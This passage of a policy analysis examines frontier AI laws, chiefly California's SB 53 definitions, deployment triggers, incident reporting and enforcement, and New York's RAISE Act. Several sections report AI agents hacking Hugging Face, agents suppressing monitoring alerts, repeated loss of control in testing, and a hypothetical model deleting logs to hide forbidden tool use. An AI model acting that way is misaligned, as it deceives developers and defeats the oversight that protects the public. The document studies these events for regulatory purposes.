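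Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Presumably it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The Diffusion Rule would not have required this, since it did not restrict API access. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

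## California's SB 53: which models and developers are covered

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. Both bills use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order, but they differ in their financial tests and in how they treat later changes to a model.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), sets out the bill's definitions as they stood in June 2024. A "covered model" was one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers would have estimated this cost themselves, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

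The cost test could have excluded a model above the computing threshold. A chip with the top speed used in the earlier examples, 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, performs about 3.2 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40 percent utilisation, so 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered the model at $4 an hour, when the run costs about $123 million, but not at $3 an hour, when it costs about $93 million. Falling cloud prices would have gradually narrowed the bill's coverage.

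Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute was a "covered model derivative", as was an exact copy or a copy connected to new tools. The original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives, including a duty to take reasonable safeguards against their causing critical harm. Of the derivatives, it had to be able to shut down only those it controlled, so it did not have to build an off switch into weights that other people had downloaded.

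The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let a state regulator change both computing thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. A late text of the bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition every year.

Newsom objected to size as a measure of risk. In his veto message, he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its September 2025 analysis of the next bill,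 quotes the message at length.

These objections conflict, because a lower threshold would have covered more of the small models that worried Newsom but also put strict standards on more basic functions. SB 53 kept the threshold at 10^26 and has no test for how people use a model, so his criticism of size applies to it almost as well. He signed it anyway, probably because it requires much less of the companies it covers. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage such risks.

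### From January to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a statement of intent that imposed no rules. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a news organisation's record of the bill's versions, shows that by spring the bill aimed to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysed that version in April. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, when it still had none of the transparency rules it is now known for.

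Those rules arrived on 8 July, after a working group, which Newsom had convened following the veto, published its report. The new text covered a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047 and New York's bill, it had no financial test, as the legislative tracking firm MultiState pointed out in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

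A committee soon added a revenue threshold. The July analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), proposed setting it at $100 million a year to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By 2 September the figure was $500 million, according to another analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments that month also split developers into two tiers.

| Version | Developers covered | Who could change the definition |
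|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | A state regulator for the computing thresholds, from 2027 |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Those who had begun training a foundation model above 10^26 operations | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, with the July committee amendments | The same, with a $100 million revenue threshold | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
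| SB 53, as signed | Those who have begun training a frontier model, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The September changes addressed complaints from the bill's opponents, and most of the changes narrowed the bill. Under the July text, a company with one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its smaller foundation models, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some of them posed no material catastrophic risk. The signed law's disclosure rules do not cover the smaller models. A large developer can therefore distil a frontier model into a smaller one and release that without a transparency report, even if the smaller model keeps much of the original's ability.

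The September changes widened the bill in one respect. Under the July committee's version, a developer had to pass both the computing and revenue tests to count as a large developer, so one above the computing threshold with only $50 million in revenue would have had no duties. Under the signed law, that developer has the lighter set of duties.

Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it on 9 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed it 45–7 on 12 September. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

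### Foundation models and frontier models

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. They build on one another, starting with the "foundation model", an AI model that meets three conditions:

- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for generality of output.
- People can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

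This definition has no minimum size and doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous, but it excludes specialised models of any size. A company could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA sequences, then argue that the data was not broad and the output was not general. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but SB 53 has none. Newsom warned about this kind of specialised model in his veto message.

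A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers that can have a fractional part. Because both count, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching between them. Unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, this section of the law has no rule for counting a multiplication followed by an addition. These are usually counted as two operations, but a developer near the threshold would have a reason to argue that they are one.

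### Adding later training to the original run

The compute count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer later applies to that model.

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. It crosses the 10^26 threshold about two-thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning. If the company had released the base model first, that release would not have involved a frontier model.

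Earlier texts were less clear about this case. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the company could have argued that it had done two separate training runs, each below 10^26. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule, in the June 2024 version, applied only if the starting model was already covered, which this one wasn't. The company's opponents would have had to argue that reinforcement learning was part of the original training.

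Under the same clause, a series of modest updates can make a model a frontier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to produce a second version, and then builds a third from the second with 10^25 more, the third version's total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. If the company instead makes two separate products from the original model, each with 1.5 × 10^25 operations of further training, each product's total is 9.5 × 10^25. Neither product is a frontier model, even though the company has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, because the definition counts the computing behind each model.

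The clause doesn't mention knowledge distillation. The operations used to train a teacher model probably don't count toward its student's total, because the student is a new model and not a modified version of the teacher. It is less clear whether the operations used to run the teacher to produce the student's training data count.

### Who is a frontier developer

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that begins a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. It doesn't yet have a frontier model, because a model qualifies only once its training has used enough computing to pass the threshold.

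In the reinforcement-learning example, the date the company became a frontier developer depends on its plans. If it intended from the start to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, it qualified when it began training the base model. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after that, it qualified later. Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart without the company's internal documents.

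Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer only after starting to train a frontier model. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the definition as covering someone who "plans to train" such a model, but the enacted text does not include planning. A company that has bought its chips and scheduled a run for next month is therefore not yet a frontier developer. Under the federal reporting proposal, it would have had to notify the government of a run planned for the next six months.

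The definition is less clear about abandoned training runs. If the company stops its planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations at 5 × 10^25, it has not used enough computing power to qualify and no longer intends to. It is probably no longer a frontier developer, but the section has no procedure for leaving the category.

The definition does not exempt universities or non-profit laboratories, and it does not require a developer to be based in California or to train its models there. The law may be harder to enforce against a developer with no presence in the state.

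### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The hardest case is when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on legal documents with 10^22 operations. The fine-tuned model almost certainly counts as a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on the words "the person has used, or intends to use".

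On the natural reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer. "The person" in the definition is the start-up, which has used 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If the 2 × 10^26 operations that somebody else performed also counted towards its total, the words "the person has used" would add very little to the definition.

The argument for the other reading is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which count the computing power used in the original training run together with that used for later changes. On that reading, the start-up "used" more than 10^26 operations because they went into making its model, and a student who fine-tuned the same model on a single graphics card would also be a frontier developer. That would be hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening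 smaller companies behind the frontier", although courts must also interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes.

The legal publication Lawfare described problems with both readings. If the original run counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China, for customer service, assuming the Qwen model's total is above 10^26 operations. Because Airbnb's revenue is above $500 million, it would also face the heavier duties, even though it does nothing to advance AI. If the original run doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could build on open weights and release models at or near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, Lawfare recommended that the state count a model's cumulative computing but limit which companies qualify as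 frontier developers.

The text favours the narrower reading, but that reading leaves a gap in coverage. The start-up's model is a frontier model, yet the start-up has no duties for it, and the original company didn't release this version. The same gap arises if one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model on a cumulative count, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer.

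Under SB 1047, the start-up's model in the legal-documents case would have been a derivative of a covered model, and the original developer would have kept some duties for it. If the start-up had used 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the developer itself. SB 53 dropped that approach, so on the narrower reading a company can fine-tune someone else's frontier model with up to 10^26 operations of its own before the law covers it.

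### Large frontier developers

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

The affiliate rule prevents a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. Revenue of every kind counts, so a laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would have to include the chain's grocery sales. An investor with a minority stake and no control isn't an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. The money it invests doesn't count either, because an investment is not revenue. A start-up could therefore raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training and remain outside the upper tier.

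Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company can stay in the lower tier for months after its sales pass $500 million. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not become large until 1 January 2027. Using the previous year's revenue also lets a company know its status for the whole year soon after the year begins.

For example, a laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $100 million in revenue the previous year, with no affiliates, is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it doesn't have to publish a frontier AI framework. Under the committee's July version of the bill, this laboratory would have been right at the threshold that determined whether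 a developer had all of the obligations or none.

If a company with $600 million in revenue bought the laboratory, the two would be affiliates. The laboratory would probably become a large frontier developer immediately, though the section is not entirely clear on whether an affiliate's revenue from before the purchase counts.

### The wider class in the whistleblower chapter

SB 53 also added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The rest of the act refers to frontier models, but this chapter's definitions refer to foundation models, so the chapter covers dangers from foundation models of any size.

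Suppose a frontier developer has a small model, trained with 10^24 operations, and an employee responsible for assessing risks finds that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer need not publish a transparency report on that model. But it may not retaliate against the employee for reporting the danger to the Attorney General if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies while a large model is in training and has not yet passed 10^26 operations.

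The legislature gave no explicit reason for the difference. It may be a remnant of the July text, which used "foundation model" throughout before the September amendments substituted "frontier model" in the disclosure rules. The difference also makes practical sense, because an employee shouldn't have to work out how many operations were used to train a model before reporting a danger. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

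The wider class applies only to models, and the employer must still be a frontier developer. Someone at a company that has trained only small models therefore gets no protection from this chapter and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The yearly review

Section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend whether and how to update them so that the first two keep covering models and developers at the frontier, and the third keeps covering well-resourced frontier developers. The review doesn't cover the definitions of "foundation model" or "deploy".

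The department can only advise on the definition, although Lawfare described it as able to make updates itself. Any change requires a new law, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 unless the legislature acts. The July text would have delegated much more power, letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, though not to add poorly resourced developers or those well behind the frontier. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value would depend partly on whether California keeps the definition current.

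The department's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the criteria that the statute sets for its recommendations:

- It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a definition in federal law or regulation as far as that fits the act's purposes.
- It must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
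- It should aim for definitions that let developers know before they train or deploy a model whether the law will cover them.
- It should aim for simple definitions.
- It should aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

The last three favour numbers such as training compute and revenue over tests of a model's abilities, which a company can't run before it trains the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capability, since more efficient training could let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. Such criteria would come closer to answering Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but they would make it harder to predict which models are covered. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to verify when a model is close to the threshold.

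The department has little federal law to align with so far. The capability definition in Executive Order 14409 is a kind of federal standard, but an executive order is arguably neither a law nor a regulation, and outsiders would find it nearly impossible to verify a definition that relies on classified tests.

The first report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. In August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's tracker of agency reports, listed the January deadline but no filing date or document.

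Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened by executive order in September. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and give officials power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals concern what developers must do and are separate from the review, in which the Department of Technology must still advise the legislature on which developers the law should cover.

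## California's SB 53: what deployment, internal use and incidents trigger

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties begin at different stages of a model's development and use. The main public duty, publishing a transparency report, applies when a developer deploys the model, so the definition of deployment determines whether and when a report is due.

### What counts as deploying a model

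Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party, but the definition in AGORA's copy of the law has one exception, for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A contractor can therefore try to elicit bad behavior from an unreleased model without this counting as deployment. Without the exception, a developer would have to publish its transparency report before it had the results of any outside testing.

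The law doesn't define "available", "third party" or "primary purpose". It sets no minimum number of users for a model to be "available" and doesn't seem to require a public launch or a price, so a developer that opens its API to a single customer has probably deployed the model, even if the customer never sends a request.

"Third party" is harder to apply when companies belong to the same group. The law defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue. If a laboratory lets its parent company use a new model, the laboratory could argue that the model never left the business. The Attorney General could answer that the parent is a separate legal person.

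A developer that wants to delay its transparency report has the most room to argue over the words "primary purpose." Suppose it gives 200 software companies early access for two months, and they use the model for real work and send back bug reports. The developer's main purpose may be to collect those reports, while the companies mainly want to write their software, and the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Charging for access would weaken the developer's claim that it mainly wanted the bug reports.

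### From the first day of training to release

For example, two companies might each start a 90-day training run on 1 February, planned at 3 × 10^26 operations. One had $2 billion in revenue last year, which makes it a large frontier developer, and the other had only $100 million.

| Stage | Every frontier developer | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Protect whistleblowers; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; run an anonymous internal channel for concerns |
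| Extensive internal use | Nothing further | Review the risks under its framework; send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments |
| Release | Publish a basic transparency report | Add summaries of its risk assessments |
| Release of a substantially modified version | Publish a new basic report | Add the same summaries |
| Critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing further |

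Neither company has to tell California that it has started training.

The large developer's main document is its framework, which must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. The company, not the law, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, and it must then comply with what it wrote.

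SB 53 doesn't make clear when a newcomer's first framework is due. The framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and a first-time developer has none until its run passes 10^26 operations. At a steady pace, that would happen after 30 days, in early March. The law has no deadline for a first framework and no grace period for a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million. A cautious company would publish its framework before starting the run.

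In the example, training ends in early May and the company's own engineers use the model until the end of August. This internal use isn't deployment, so neither company has to publish a transparency report. But the large developer's framework must cover how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively" either, but it probably includes letting the model write most of the company's code and not fifty engineers trying it for a week.

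The large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" and tells OES in writing. On a three-month schedule, OES would receive at least one summary during the four months of internal use. On a six-month schedule, it might receive nothing before the release. The law gives OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

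If both companies release their models on 1 September, each must publish a transparency report by then. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but not how dangerous the model is. The large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

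Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In November the large developer trains its model further and gives customers the new version. It needs a new transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified", another term the law leaves undefined. A test based on compute wouldn't work well, because a small amount of further training could make a model much better at hacking. The large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The smaller company has no framework, so it must rely on the undefined term alone. Switching off a safety filter is a borderline case, because the filter is often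 separate software and the model's weights stay the same.

### A company bound by its own promises

SB 53 doesn't itself forbid any release. No official has to approve a model, and a developer can publish alarming test results at the same time as it opens the API. But a large developer's own framework can forbid a release. If the company commits in its framework not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons until certain safeguards are in place, it breaks the law by releasing the model without them.

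The company can also change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law doesn't define this term. Read literally, the 30-day rule would let a company drop a promise on 31 August, release the model on 1 September and publish the new framework on 30 September. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with its published framework, so an unpublished change can't excuse a breach. That looks like the better reading, because otherwise the duty to comply would barely constrain companies.

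### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Whether an incident is reportable depends on the kind of incident and usually on whether anyone was hurt, not on whether the model has been deployed. The form that OES provides must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use.

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
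| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on a catastrophic scale, which can be property damage alone |
| The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The harm needed to make an incident reportable depends on the type of incident. A developer must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it injures even one person. If nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report a theft, even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only if the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share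 price doesn't count toward that sum.

An attack on another company's computers usually falls outside the list for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that this attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer might have to report before serious harm occurs. To qualify, the model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer, and do so outside a test designed to provoke deception. The episode must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge. For example, if a model doing ordinary programming work deletes log entries to hide its use of a forbidden tool, that could qualify if it demonstrates such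 a risk. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a possible case, in which OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts.

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may have a later deadline.

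Members of the public can report incidents too, though OES is only required to review developers' reports. OES may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

The whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider list, in which a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage. The chapter uses this list to decide which employees it protects, not what they may disclose. Those employees can report a breach of the law, or a catastrophic danger before any incident happens. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is therefore partly mistaken in criticising the list as a high bar for employees to meet. Luskin is correct that the chapter leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors.

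### A penalty for large developers only

The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty section names only a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework.

The Attorney General therefore can't fine a smaller frontier developer under this section for breaching its duties, such as publishing a transparency report when it releases a model. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so he might be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. An employee can also sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

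A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The section doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100.

### The first year in force

Anthropic published its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025 (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). By summer 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, judged that these documents had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds and outside assessment, but not to set numerical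 thresholds or hire an auditor.

Some companies may now keep a voluntary policy alongside the framework the law requires. TensorFeed, an unsigned website and so a weak source, reports that Anthropic does this and that OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in May 2026. Companies could then put their stricter promises in the voluntary policy, which the law doesn't make binding. That policy still carries some legal risk, because no frontier developer may make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a statement is exempt if it was reasonable and made in good faith, while the duty to follow the required framework has no such exemption.

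Much less is known about what companies have filed with the state. The law's reporting portal accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries, but its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count of either. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The law also exempts the internal-use summaries.

OES must produce its first anonymised report on incidents by 1 January 2027. The report's entry in California's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The report may not contain much, because if Brookings is right that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, OES will find it hard to give details without revealing which company it means.

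The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. His main action against a frontier developer relied on older laws. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, after announcing an investigation in September. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53.

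Those laws carry lower penalties than SB 53 but allow other remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. He also wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

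By then, OpenAI had asked for a stricter law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that on 21 August the company proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted OpenAI as also asking for security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. OpenAI made the proposal in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to pass it.

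### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that the company had violated its own safety framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the claim and the company's reply.

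Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models by the harm they could help cause. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. According to the Midas Project, the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place before the release.

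OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has a High cyber rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

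The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

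The claim is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would help it more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements. OpenAI did nothing wrong by publishing the clarification with the model if the system card merely explained what the framework already meant, but if the card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification.

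The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models in large-scale internal use.

### Whether the duties are too weak or too costly

Many critics think SB 53 requires too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", while managing catastrophic risk would take demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required audits. An advocacy group's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), added that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks,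 so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, a watchdog raised the issue and a magazine reported it, but nobody outside OpenAI could settle how autonomous the model was.

The law may also encourage companies to make vague commitments, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release. The gaps that the Future of Life Institute found are consistent with this, but SB 53 may not have caused them.

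The best answer to these critics is that the state needed information before it could write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease that problem by making companies disclose evidence about the risks, which government bodies can then verify. Senator Wiener has also treated the law as a beginning. In February he said it was too soon to judge it and predicted that audits could return under the next governor (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

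This answer works better for the frameworks than for the incident reports. In February, the public could hold OpenAI to its framework. But the law, which was meant to collect evidence about dangerous models, did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet it had made only 27 such incidents public, IBTimes UK reported. Ziosi's report acknowledges that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

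Other critics make the opposite complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records their view that the requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. The Reason Foundation answered that SB 53 leaves room for experiment because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements or approval before release. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mostly adds confidential summaries and the legal risk of breaking a written promise. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report has seven simple items, which would cost almost nothing compared with a training run of 10^26 operations.

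OpenAI's request for more rules suggests that the largest companies can afford the current ones, but it is weaker evidence that their smaller competitors can. If California required every frontier developer to monitor its models during training, a start-up would have to pay for that monitoring before it had a model to sell.

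## New York's RAISE Act: the 2025 text and the 2026 amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two very different versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment and banned deployments that were too dangerous, but the replacement dropped both provisions.

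### Three texts under one name

Many summaries of the act mix its versions, partly because there is a third text, the bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025 as S6953 (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)). That bill required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Lawmakers removed both provisions before passing the amended version, S6953-B (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)).

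The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* mistakenly lists the audits and employee protections among the provisions that the 2026 amendment removed. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the final version as combining California's $500 million revenue test with the June text's cost and distillation tests, but none of the three texts contains that combination.

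| | Introduced, March 2025 (S6953) | Passed in June 2025, signed in December (S6953-B) | Amendment signed in March 2026 (S8828) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | The same | A foundation model above 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | All students of such a model | Students costing more than $5 million | No separate test |
| Developer with the main duties | Over $100 million in total compute cost, with one model above $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute cost | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, with affiliates |
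| Own use counts as deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly audit and employee protections | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

### The cost test

Under the June text, an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations was a frontier model if its "compute cost" exceeded $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of this cost by pricing the computing used in the final training run at the average published US rate for cloud computing when training started.

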